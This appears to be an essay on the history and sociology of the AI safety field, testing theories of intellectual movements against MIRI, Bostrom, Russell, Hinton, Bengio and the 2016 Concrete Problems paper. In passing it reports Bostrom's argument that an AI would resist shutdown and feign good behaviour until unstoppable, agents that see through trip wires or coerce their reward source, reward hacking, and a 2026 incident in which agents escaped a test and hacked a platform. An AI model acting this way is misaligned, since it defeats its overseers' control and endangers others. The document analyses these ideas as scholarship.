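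One of three subgroups dealt with loss of control and reviewed earlier writing about an intelligence explosion. Horvitz and Selman reported "overall skepticism" about such an explosion, a coming singularity, and large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The group recommended telling people outside the field about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and turning their attention to more practical, shorter-term problems. The other subgroups considered such problems, including privacy, criminal uses of AI, and legal liability when an autonomous system does something costly and unforeseen.

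The chairs' summary mentions Ray Kurzweil, who wrote optimistic books about the singularity, and Isaac Asimov's stories about robots, but neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom. The panel seems to have been responding to popular culture more than to any organised group. If these insiders had a complaint, it was about the public's fears. Selman later recalled in *Intelligence Explosion* that the warnings "came from outside AI" and had struck the panel as too alarmist.

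This is about as clear a case against proposition 1 as one could expect. By 2009 outsiders had a programme, staff and donors, while prominent members of the field had looked at the same concern and dismissed it, though not carelessly. Some panellists wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that researchers could work out how likely one was. Although the group rejected the outsiders' main reason for such work, it agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, to minimise unexpected outcomes. Many AI safety researchers later did similar work.

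*One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traces the long-running project of that name, which studies the effects of AI, back to the panel. About five years after the panel, Selman noticed a change of mood among a good fraction of AI researchers. He attributed it mainly to machine perception beginning to work, which would suggest that the technology changed their minds more than the outsiders did.

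### From movement-building to research

The Singularity Institute spent much of its first decade gathering supporters. It launched the Singularity Summit in 2006, and Yudkowsky's blog posts led to the creation of LessWrong. In the Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), its director, Luke Muehlhauser, declared "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". He wrote that the Institute now had enough supporters to find qualified researchers if it had the money to hire them. It had already published more than thirty research papers, but it would spend a much larger share of its funds on research in 2013.

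At a week-long research workshop in November 2012, Yudkowsky worked on logic and probability with two people from Google and Paul Christiano of the University of California, Berkeley, according to MIRI (2013). AI researchers respected both institutions, though none of the three was a senior figure in machine learning.

The Institute also sold the Summit to Singularity University, a separate organisation, and agreed to change its own name to avoid confusion. In January 2013 it announced that it would become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In its announcement of the new name (2013), MIRI acknowledged that the name did not describe its work in any detail and presented this as an advantage. University departments and research organisations had long used very general names, and MIRI listed several, including those of Stanford's and MIT's AI laboratories. When its new website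 opened, MIRI said it had recently shifted from "movement-building" to technical research.

A commercial deal forced the Institute to drop the word "Singularity" from its name, and the Institute chose the replacement with researchers in mind. Muehlhauser interviewed Frickel eighteen months after the announcement, so the interview doesn't show that he applied movement theory to the choice, and copying the names of university laboratories requires no knowledge of sociology.

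### Aspirants who ask to be let in

A different theory of new fields fits these last steps better. In *New Academic Fields as Admittance-Seeking Social Movements*, Hambrick and Chen (2008) wanted to explain why some aspiring academic communities survive and prosper. Their main case was strategic management, which began as "business policy", a business-school course with little research behind it and low academic prestige. The people who turned it into a research field were low-status aspirants who needed established scholars to admit them, rather than leading scholars rebelling against their own discipline.

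In Hambrick and Chen's model, such a group has to do three things:

- **Differentiation.** It argues that an important set of problems falls outside what existing fields do. Ideally it does this without telling the neighbours that their own work is bad.
- **Mobilisation.** It brings together people with a shared interest, takes advantage of favourable conditions, and sets up conferences, societies and journals.
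- **Legitimacy building.** It makes an intellectual case for the new subject and adopts the methods and manners of respected fields nearby.

Both theories borrow from research on social movements, and they agree that organisation and resources matter. They differ most on who starts a field and how the founders treat the people already in charge.

| Question | Frickel and Gross | Hambrick and Chen | AI safety, 2000 to 2013 |
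|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it? | More likely with discontented high-status insiders | Low-status aspirants | A self-taught writer and his donors, then a young philosopher |
| How do they treat established scholars? | They challenge them, protected by their own standing | They court them | They mostly went around AI researchers until about 2012 |
| What wins acceptance? | Resources, personal recruitment and suitable framing | A distinct problem, organisation and respectable methods | Little acceptance in machine learning by 2013 |

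Hambrick and Chen's model is clearly better on who starts a field, and the order of events also fits it. Yudkowsky had distinguished Friendly AI as a separate problem by 2001, the Institute built a following from about 2006, and it began to look more like an academic laboratory in 2012 and 2013.

The model fits less well before 2012, because the Institute wasn't seeking academic acceptance. In 2001 it planned to build the decisive AI itself, so the approval of computer science departments would have mattered little. The early teachers of business policy, by contrast, already had jobs in business schools and wanted their colleagues' respect. Differentiation was also harder for AI safety. A management scholar could tell economists that firms' strategies deserved separate study without accusing them of anything, but Yudkowsky was telling AI researchers that success in their life's work might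 kill everyone. Because this challenged the researchers' work, Frickel and Gross's definition of a movement fits AI safety better than the idea of a group seeking acceptance.

Bostrom's institute is closer to Hambrick and Chen's aspirants, since it had university posts and published in academic journals from the start. But a philosophy faculty admitted it, and AI researchers had no part in that decision.

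### Can proposition 1 survive an outsider's movement?

Proposition 1 is only about probabilities. If it is true, complaints from high-status insiders should be more common among programmes that became movements than among programmes in general, so one movement without them is only weak evidence against it. Suppose movement theory implied that senior insiders start 80 per cent of movements, and a rival theory implied 50 per cent. The probability that outsiders founded a given movement would then be 0.2 under movement theory and 0.5 under the rival. Observing one such movement would cut the odds on movement theory relative to the rival to two-fifths of what they were, which would weaken the theory but fall well short of refuting it.

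Drexler's movement and AI safety aren't independent cases, so they can't be counted as two separate losses with a combined factor of 0.16. The Foresight Institute published Yudkowsky's 2001 announcement, called him a "Senior Associate", and reminded readers to attend a Singularity group at that weekend's Foresight Gathering. AI safety drew part of its first audience from molecular nanotechnology, so Yudkowsky had an easier start than Drexler.

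The proposition is probabilistic, so the Singularity Institute doesn't refute it, but the mechanism behind the proposition is more useful for explaining the institute. Established scholars are supposed to lead movements because they can withstand the damage that dissent does to their reputations. Yudkowsky had no academic reputation to damage, donors paid his salary, and he could publish on the web without peer review. When dissent carries so little risk, people don't need high status to withstand it, so outsiders should found movements more often than they could when everything depended on journals and university posts.

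This seems largely right, although it narrows proposition 1 to movements whose members need academic careers. Of the two substitutes for status, patrons probably mattered more than the web, because Drexler and Peterson had started a similar organisation in 1986 without the web. The web made it much easier to reach sympathetic readers who lived far apart, and the Institute at first operated mainly online.

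Neither substitute did much for people who already had careers that dissent could still damage. When the Institute was choosing its new name, researchers warned that they could feel awkward working for an organisation that sounded too narrow or "partisan".

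## Established scientists who took up AI safety from 2014

When the Singularity Institute became MIRI in 2013, it had hardly any backers among leading AI researchers. Ten years later, two of the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, were warning that AI might wipe out humanity. Proposition 1 predicts such high-status insiders, but they arrived long after the movement had an organisation.

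### A philosopher's book and its readers

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in July 2014. Bostrom argued that we can infer little about a machine's goals from its intelligence, so a very capable machine could pursue something worthless. Whatever its goal, it would usually do better by staying switched on and acquiring resources, which would bring it into conflict with people. Testing might not reveal the danger, because a clever enough machine would behave well until nobody could stop it. Bostrom complained that many people were making machines more capable while very few were working out how to control them.

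Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and the astronomer Martin Rees praised the book, and Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) also links widely repeated warnings by Musk and Stephen Hawking to the book. These people brought the subject enormous publicity, but only Russell had standing as an AI researcher.

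### Russell's complaint about AI research

Russell, who had written the leading AI textbook with Peter Norvig, urged colleagues in late 2014 to rethink the goals of their research. *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014), from CSER, a Cambridge centre he advised, quotes him as saying that doing so required no proof of disaster, "just a convincing argument pointing to a more-than-infinitesimal possibility".

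AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* attributes the risk to a machine's ability to make good decisions, not to consciousness. "Good" here means good according to a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes, and nobody knows how to write one that captures everything people value. If the formula scores only some features of the world, a powerful optimiser will often push the others to extreme values when that raises the score even slightly. For example, a machine scored only on crop yield could use all the water in a river for irrigation.

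Russell complained that AI researchers had followed statistics and economics in taking the goal as given from outside, so when a system did something terrible, they blamed the goal and not the system. "Why isn't it the AI system's fault?" he asked. His complaint fits proposition 1 because it was about a central intellectual tendency and he had the right kind of status. He still makes a version of it. According to Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026), he said in November 2026 that developers had long concentrated on useful programs and neglected ethics.

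But Russell was partly passing on what outsiders and one eminent predecessor had been saying for years. A LessWrong commenter notes in *AI value alignment problem / AI goal alignment problem* that Russell's 2009 textbook already mentioned Yudkowsky and Steve Omohundro, who had argued that advanced machines would try to preserve themselves. In slides on MIRI's website, Russell also quoted Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning about machines whose purposes differ from ours.

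### The Puerto Rico meeting and the 2015 letter

On 2–4 January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit concerned with existential risk, and CSER hosted a private conference in Puerto Rico where AI researchers met people from the movement. According to CRASSH, a humanities research centre at Cambridge, Jaan Tallinn paid for it. Tallinn was already one of MIRI's largest donors, so the movement arranged and financed the conference where it won over many of its sponsors. Six months earlier, Frickel had told Muehlhauser that winning ideas are those whose champions organise support "by building networks and alliances".

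An open letter followed on 11 January. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) counts over 70 early signatories, including the three founders of DeepMind, Norvig, and Tom Dietterich, who was then president of the AAAI. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Muehlhauser also signed. Dietterich and another signatory, Eric Horvitz, had belonged to the AAAI panel that in 2009 reported "overall skepticism" about loss of control. Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time the AAAI's magazine printed the letter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015).

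The 7,000 signatures on the Future of Life Institute's 2015 letter are better evidence that safety had become respectable to mention than that leading researchers were dissatisfied with their field. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* calls AI's potential benefits "huge" and asks for research on how to get them while avoiding pitfalls. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award, all signed it, though they now disagree sharply about the danger.

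### A base at Berkeley

Russell opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in August 2016, with help from an Open Philanthropy grant. Doctoral students could now work on the control of advanced AI under a senior computer scientist in one of the field's best departments, which Bostrom's institute could not offer.

The Center also had a research problem to give its students, which Wiener and I. J. Good had lacked. Russell proposed building machines that are uncertain about what people want and have to learn it from them. Here is a simple case that he and his colleagues analysed. A robot is considering an action whose value to its owner, $U$, it doesn't know. It can act, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or let the owner decide. If the owner knows $U$ and permits the action only when it is positive, the robot never loses by waiting for permission:

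$$E[\max(U,0)] \ge \max(E[U],\,0)$$

If $U$ is 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, acting at once is worth 2 on average, while letting the owner decide is worth 6. The robot therefore has a reason to leave its off switch alone. That reason disappears if the robot is certain of $U$, and weakens if the owner makes mistakes. Still, a student could publish work that extends or criticizes this model.

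Russell set out the programme for general readers in *Human Compatible* (2019). Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) calls the book "crystallized proof" that top scientists took AI safety seriously, and says it served that purpose better than *Superintelligence*, whose author was a philosopher.

### Hinton and Bengio

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023. Later that month, the Future of Life Institute called in a public letter for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Bengio and Russell signed it, but Hinton did not. In early May, Hinton, who was 75, announced that he had left Google so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this would affect the company.

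Hinton said he no longer thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away. One reason was that many copies of a digital system can learn different things and share them immediately, which brains can't do. He was worried because machine learning's methods worked so well, which is hardly a grievance against the field. His status gave him only limited protection. Nobody in the field could have damaged his reputation much, but he still felt he had to leave his employer before he could speak freely.

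Since then he has mainly addressed the public and governments. "Now we're creating alien beings", he told the *Guardian* in October 2026, and said people had only a couple of years to adapt. Constantin (2026), in *'We're creating alien beings'*, reports that Hinton puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity in the coming decades at 10 to 20 per cent. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called this figure "not grounded on science". Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk rather than predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10 per cent chance of crashing. This is a fair argument for caution if the risk is 10 per cent, but it doesn't support the estimate itself. Hinton planned to give EU leaders the same warning at an informal summit on AI in November, according to Sanganee (2026), in *Nobelprisvindende professor advarer*.

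Bengio fits the theory better. CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026) describes him as the most cited scientist alive, and he objects to the field's effort to build agents, meaning systems that pursue goals on their own. In 2025 he founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict things without pursuing goals. That is a rival research programme, though he has also campaigned for regulation.

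### From colleagues to governments

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, signed by Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of others, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* says that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a short statement could help them do so. This closely resembles the mechanism behind proposition 1, in which eminent people make dissent safer for everyone else. But the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, and the sentence doesn't criticise anyone.

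The International AI Safety Report gave the subject a more official standing. Governments commissioned the report after a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and Bengio chaired it. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The report summarises the evidence and makes no policy recommendations. On loss of control, the 2025 edition recorded that some experts thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and some thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. Outsiders in 2005 could hardly have expected this much official recognition, though the report doesn't take their side.

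Later statements asked governments for increasingly specific things. Fortune (2024) covered one in which scientists wanted national authorities to respond to AI incidents and eventually an international body. A year later signatories of another called for international "red lines", such as a ban on giving AI command of nuclear weapons, by the end of 2026, as SpaceDaily reported. In October 2025, according to the Center for AI Safety, 50,000 people, including top AI scientists, called for a moratorium on superintelligence. The demands in 2026 were narrower:

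- In July, researchers asked the US government to help launch a safety initiative, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that many of them didn't want a pause, only the option of slowing down later.
- In September, more than 20 researchers urged governments to prepare for an intelligence explosion. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, lists Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist and Horvitz among them. Seventeen years earlier, Horvitz had chaired the panel that doubted such an explosion would happen.
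- In October, Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) covered a letter that Hinton and Bengio also signed. It asked for standards for containing AI models that can hack, and for a record of the times when containment fails.

Russell objects to his field's intellectual habits, and Bengio partly agrees. Hinton's complaint, like those in most of the letters since 2023, is about what companies are doing and what governments are failing to do. This difference affects what the scientists' status can achieve. It can give them access to ministers, as it did for the geneticists who worried about chemical mutagens, but a new law on containment wouldn't require machine learning researchers to think differently about goals.

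### Eminent opponents

LeCun shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and was Meta's chief AI scientist before he founded his own company, AMI Labs. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him on an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", that their enclosures were "leaky and horribly designed", and that such incidents are "totally preventable".

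LeCun's best argument is that AI improves gradually and in many areas, so a machine able to dominate humanity could not appear suddenly. He made this argument in Seoul on 12 October 2026, according to Park (박, 2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*. He also thought that, with proper standards, developing AI would be safer than building jets. Engineers made jets safe by studying failures and correcting the design, and if AI also fails in small steps, its developers can do the same.

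The disagreement is about whether failures will stay small enough to learn from. "If it takes over, you don't get a second chance", Hinton told the *Guardian*. LeCun also said in Seoul that today's AI mostly reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software. But AI research depends on those skills. The September paper cites Anthropic's figures, which show that AI did 26 per cent of the company's research and development work with only light supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March. That makes it less safe to assume progress will be gradual, though it doesn't show that anyone will lose control.

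Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning and Russell's former colleague at Berkeley, thinks Hinton's argument fails much earlier. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), he broke it into steps: we understand how the brain works, we can reproduce it in silicon, and combining what many copies learn will produce superintelligence. "None of the steps in this argument is credible", he said. He called the July incident bad engineering and said chemical engineers would never allow explosions just to see how bad they could get. Jordan and LeCun both blame the companies for how they run their systems, so they could support stricter engineering standards without accepting any argument about extinction.

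High status, then, doesn't predict which side a machine learning researcher will take. Proposition 1 allows for eminent opponents, and Frickel and Gross's definition of a movement requires resistance. But the opponents' status helps their side too, because a student who hears Hinton's warning can cite LeCun or Jordan as a respectable reason to ignore it.

### When did the movement begin?

Whether all this supports proposition 1 depends on when AI safety emerged. The Singularity Institute opened in 2000, and by 2009 AI safety had a programme, an organised group and some resistance. If it had emerged by then, Russell, Hinton and Bengio came too late to have caused it. If it emerged in 2014, Russell's complaint came at the right time to support the proposition.

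Some evidence supports dating the movement's emergence to 2014. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) describes AI safety and AI ethics as "substantially formalized from the mid-2010s", while tracing the intellectual roots of AI safety to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. But formalization comes after emergence. The fourteen years of staff, donors, conferences and papers before 2014 would also need another name, and the theory would still have to explain why that activity happened without any insiders.

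The history looks much more like one movement entering AI research than two movements, one founded by outsiders and another started by Russell inside the field. A separate movement led by Russell would have had its own people, money and ideas, but Tallinn paid for the Puerto Rico meeting, Yudkowsky signed the letter, and Russell had known of Yudkowsky's work since at least 2009. Proposition 1 may help explain why the movement entered the field when it did, but that is a different claim from the one Frickel and Gross made.

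The earlier date for the movement's emergence seems right, so the later sponsors are not evidence for proposition 1. Their contribution belongs under proposition 2, because prestige is a resource. In the history of chemical mutagens, by contrast, Lederberg and Muller complained for eighteen years before anyone organised. These two cases suggest that a high-status complaint and an organisation can each exist for a long time without the other.

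### Did the endorsements cause the growth?

| Date | Advance in AI | Endorsement | Money or growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Deep learning wins a major image-recognition contest | | |
| January 2015 | | Open letter | Tallinn funds the meeting; Musk gives $10 million |
| 2016 | DeepMind's AlphaGo beats a Go champion | Russell opens his Center | Open Philanthropy grant |
| 2021 | | | AI safety still "nascent" |
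| November 2022 | ChatGPT | | |
| Spring 2023 | GPT-4 | Hinton, Bengio and the extinction statement | Applications to a large training programme rise steeply in these years |

In 2015 money came before and after the endorsement. Musk announced his donation on 15 January, four days after the letter, according to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons. But he had attended the meeting and had been worried since at least the previous summer, so the other signatures probably didn't persuade him. The signatories also gave a technological reason for signing: they thought rapid progress had made the research timely, according to Galef (2015) in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*.

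The following six years are the best evidence of what endorsement could do by itself. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) calls AI safety "still a nascent research community" despite the support of Russell and Bostrom. Workshops and panels on it had become regular events at the big AI conferences, but it had no independent conference. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) makes the same point in almost the same words, so the two papers amount to one observation. The endorsements had gained the field a regular place at conferences but not general acceptance. The AI professor David Krueger told Transformer that, until quite recently, most academics still thought it "very fringe".

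Interest in AI safety rose much faster after ChatGPT's release. Applications to MATS, a training programme for new safety researchers, went up roughly twentyfold in three years, and Transformer describes safety research as gaining ground in ordinary computer science departments. Hinton and Bengio spoke out within six months of the release, so the timing doesn't show how much of the growth was due to them and how much to the technology. The technology had alarmed them too, so it probably caused both their endorsement and much of the growth. The pause letter had famous signatories, but according to Tech Policy Press it "did nothing to slow AI's momentum".

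Technology can't be the whole explanation for why established scientists took up AI safety, because LeCun and Jordan saw the same systems and weren't alarmed. Hinton and Bengio may have influenced what newcomers worried about more than how many newcomers there were. Someone unsettled by ChatGPT could have gone to work on misinformation or job losses, but two of the field's most famous scientists were saying that the problem was extinction. This is plausible, but testing it would require asking the newcomers why they came.

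Some endorsements followed success. Paul Christiano gave the 2026 Hinton Lectures in Toronto, an annual series that Hinton hosts. By then he had led alignment research at OpenAI and sat on the board of its foundation (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). He had needed an eminent sponsor in machine learning far more in 2012, when he was a Berkeley researcher joining MIRI's workshop.

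## Concrete Problems in AI Safety: restating the complaint for machine learning researchers

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, June 2016) described the dangers of AI almost without mentioning superintelligence. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked at Google's deep-learning laboratory with Chris Olah and Dan Mané. John Schulman was at OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford and Paul Christiano at Berkeley. They wrote for other machine learning researchers, whom the movement's founders had mostly failed to reach. The paper is therefore the best case in AI safety for testing proposition 4, on framing ideas to fit colleagues' concerns.

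Amodei and colleagues called their subject "accidents", meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. They thought AI would probably be "overwhelmingly beneficial". They wrote that people could discuss accidents usefully without bringing up extreme scenarios, and that talk of such scenarios could lead to imprecise speculation.

### A cleaning robot and five problems

Most of the paper is about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. Its running example is an imaginary robot that cleans an office, and the robot can go wrong in five ways:

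- Negative side effects: if the reward covers only cleaning, the robot may knock over a vase because that is quicker than going round it.
- Reward hacking: a robot that earns its reward by seeing no mess may simply close its eyes.
- Scalable oversight: people can't check every decision, so the robot has to learn from a few careful judgements that a stray sweet wrapper is rubbish and a stray phone isn't.
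- Safe exploration: the robot should try out new ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: methods that worked in a factory may do damage in an office, and the robot should notice when its surroundings are unfamiliar.

The treatment of side effects is typical. A designer can't list every vase in advance, so an obvious remedy is to penalise change in general. In a simple version,

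$$\text{score} = \text{task reward} - \lambda\, d(s_t, s_0)$$

where $s_0$ is the office at the start, $s_t$ is the office now, $d$ measures how much they differ, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Unfortunately this robot would also try to stop people from moving their own chairs. Amodei and colleagues suggest comparing the office with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still. But standing still isn't always harmless either, for instance when the robot is carrying a heavy box.

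"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed experiments for each problem. For side effects, a researcher could build a toy world with a block to move and vases in the way, rearrange the vases every time, and see whether a program learns to avoid them without being told. For oversight, a researcher could take a standard exercise such as balancing a pole on a cart, show the program its reward in only 10 per cent of attempts, and see whether it still learns nearly as fast. A doctoral student could start on either experiment with ordinary equipment and without having a view on superintelligence. Neither Drexler nor I. J. Good had given readers anything like these experiments.

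### What the restatement kept

MIRI argues that safety research is needed because a system whose objectives don't capture our real ones will probably have incentives that "catastrophically conflict with what we actually want" (quoted in Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini's *What Is AI Safety?*). In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei and colleagues kept the idea that a system's objective can differ from what people want, but mostly left out the prediction of catastrophe.

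Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, match three of the five problems with outsiders' earlier worries. They match side effects with Bostrom's story of an AI that ruins the world to make paperclips, reward hacking with Yudkowsky's deceptive machines, and scalable oversight with the supervision of a superintelligence. The list put these worries next to two topics that machine learning researchers already took seriously. Both topics had a large technical literature, and Amodei and colleagues call one of them, safe exploration, "arguably the most studied" of the five.

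"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" leaves the intelligence explosion and human extinction out of its five problems, but it keeps some alarming ideas in technical language. In discussing reward hacking, Amodei and colleagues mention that an agent may have an incentive to coerce or harm a person who provides its reward. They also suggest planting weaknesses as trip wires, and warn that a capable agent might "see through" them and behave well only around them. This behavior is close to that of Bostrom's machine, which cooperates until nobody can stop it.

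Frickel and Gross describe "stealth" movements, whose members hide their conflict with colleagues. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" doesn't quite fit that description, because anyone who read to the end could see its connection to the AI safety movement. It cites Bostrom's book and has a paragraph on MIRI and Bostrom's institute, headed "Futurist Community". The acknowledgements thank Holden Karnofsky as well as senior Google researchers, and a Future of Life Institute grant supported Christiano.

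### Self-image, membership and ancestry

Amodei and colleagues offered AI researchers a more comfortable role than Yudkowsky had, that of a conscientious engineer who foresees accidents and designs against them. They also avoided blaming anyone, arguing that bad reward functions have general causes beyond any one designer's mistake and so deserve research. One cause is Goodhart's law, which says that a good measure stops being good once people make it a target. Even if clean floors usually go with heavy use of bleach, a robot rewarded for using bleach may pour it down the drain. The paper's framing resembles the one that presented green chemistry as simply good chemistry.

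The word "safety" was part of the same effort. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, a founding research director of Britain's AI safety institute recalls that the movement adopted "AI safety" around 2015, and interprets this as an attempt to make the worry about extinction respectable by grouping it with problems like self-driving cars that crash. The attempt partly worked, in that the institute's other research director was happy to be called an AI safety researcher, but not an "AI existential safety" researcher. People worried about extinction had popularised the longer term because "AI safety" had become too broad for them.

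A researcher recently told the same essayist, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", although "alignment" was supposed to be the narrower word. The essayist thinks the answer might have been the reverse five years earlier. These words mark membership, but newcomers can also use them to distance themselves from the people who introduced them.

The origin stories also differ by audience. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mentions an attempt more than twenty years earlier to formalise Asimov's first law of robotics. It also describes an evolutionary algorithm that was supposed to design a timekeeping circuit but instead produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer. Both stories would appeal to engineers, and neither involves transhumanists. Roytburg and Miller start with the philosophy of Bostrom and Yudkowsky and treat the 2016 paper as the point where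 it became a technical agenda. Their history is more complete, since the paper itself credits a researcher at Bostrom's institute with an earlier discussion of "low impact" agents. Some critics start the history earlier, with eugenics.

Frickel and Gross's fourth element of framing is positioning against rivals. Surprisingly, Amodei and colleagues distanced themselves most clearly from the movement's own founders, who had "not focused much on applications to modern machine learning". They were friendly towards work on fairness, privacy and transparency, and expected it to overlap fruitfully with their own.

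### The quarrel with AI ethics

That friendliness didn't last. Many AI ethics researchers think the causes of AI's harms, such as discrimination in hiring or policing, are social. The tension was several years old when the March 2023 letter calling for a pause brought it into the open. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (*Views on AI aren't binary*, 2023) collected each side's complaints about the other, but warned that the two camps are stereotypes and that many people belong to neither.

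Ethics researchers complain that safety researchers are too alike, mainly highly educated white men from affluent, secular backgrounds, and so overlook what matters to everyone else. They also say that talk of extinction diverts money and regulators' attention from people algorithms already hurt. Some ethics researchers suffered professionally for raising those harms, often at companies that now invest in the safety agenda. Safety researchers reply that their critics offer ridicule instead of arguments, for example by calling language models "spicy autocorrect". Some dispute that they have more resources than their critics. They also think it makes little sense to work only on today's harms if AI might really escape human control.

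Much of this depends on whether people will be able to build agents they can't control. Safety researchers generally expect that they eventually will, while ethics researchers put the chance close to zero for the foreseeable future. Bristow and colleagues think values matter too. Someone who wants to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, will set different priorities from someone who puts the worst-off first, even if they agree on every probability.

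Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the split between safety and ethics research. They used keyword lists and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the co-authorship links, 83.1 per cent joined people in the same category, and the figure rose to 90.7 per cent when they removed the 400 best-connected authors. About 5 per cent of the papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the two sides.

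These figures show that the groups mostly work apart, but not that they are hostile. Researchers on any subject tend to write with others who study it, and the study doesn't compare the gap between safety and ethics with the gap between, say, computer vision and translation. Also, 51 per cent of authors with at least two papers counted as "mixed" because their work matched keywords from both lists. A single match was enough, so this is weak evidence of collaboration, but it does make the fields look less separate.

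### Is the agenda too narrow?

In *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science* in 2023, Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, objected to the kind of work that *Concrete Problems* made standard. They said companies were investing in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from current systems, and Britain had just put £100 million into a task force. Yet they found the field's technical agenda inadequate and wanted a "sociotechnical" approach, which treats an AI system as part of the institutions and people around it.

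Amodei and colleagues note that there is no need to avoid a side effect everyone likes, and that the real aim is to avoid harming other people's interests. But people in an office may disagree about what the cleaning robot should leave alone, and a better distance measure won't determine whose view should count.

One reply is that the technical problem remains no matter who decides. An office that sets its rules democratically still needs a robot that won't game them. Roytburg and Miller also report engineers' complaint that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are often too vague to implement. Both replies defend technical work but don't show that it is enough. Some people in the field have accepted part of the criticism. In November 2023, Lazar co-organised a Stanford meeting of safety researchers and people who study fairness and accountability (described in Stanford HAI's *Workshop on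 Sociotechnical AI Safety*, 2024). *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* finds that the two sides want many of the same things.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini would redraw the boundary of the field. They distinguish three ideas of AI safety: work that prevents any harm from AI, work that prevents catastrophes, and a branch of safety engineering. They count *Concrete Problems* as evidence that safety researchers accept the first idea in principle, but think the field often behaves as if the second or third were true. They prefer the first for two reasons:

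1. It explains why the field's existing topics belong together. Most technical work is on present systems and applies to small and large harms alike. A language model produces hate speech for the same reason that it produces instructions for a bomb, namely what was in its training data.
2. It should reduce harm more. If only catastrophes count, some useful projects lose priority automatically, whatever their merits. Work on present systems then qualifies only if its lessons will carry over to much more powerful ones, which is uncertain.

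One objection is that a broader field would neglect catastrophes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophes would still come first if it prevented the most harm, though they suspect it doesn't. Their reply is reasonable, but the two camps disagree about which work prevents the most harm, so a shared name wouldn't settle who gets the money, though it might affect who gets invited to advise governments. Officials have used the broad meaning of safety before. According to Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights included discrimination and bias under safety.

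### Did machine learning researchers like it better?

Before ChatGPT's release, Gates and Burns (2022) ran the most direct test of how researchers respond to different versions of the argument. For *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, they gave eight readings and talks to about 28 randomly selected authors from the three main machine learning conferences. The researchers rated how much they liked each one, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

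Essays by Steinhardt, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, ranked first. They compare an "engineering" approach, which starts from problems in existing systems that may get worse, with a "philosophy" approach, which starts from very advanced systems. Joe Carlsmith's talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI ranked last, and Ajeya Cotra's essay on how deep learning could go dangerously wrong ranked next to last. Effective altruists tended to admire both. In their comments, the researchers asked for empirical evidence and AI researchers' own views, and many disliked philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fears.

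This fits proposition 4 well, but the study was a small pilot. Participants all read the material in the same order. They also knew who had written it, so they may have been responding to the authors' standing. Gates had also written one of the items, a talk about interviews with AI researchers, which ranked second even though it discusses existential risk at length. Readers on the study's LessWrong page raised the more basic problem that liking an essay isn't the same as changing your mind. Steinhardt's essays barely mention alignment. One reader guessed that a typical researcher would enjoy them and carry on as before, while someone who watched Gates's talk would at least learn that the subject exists.

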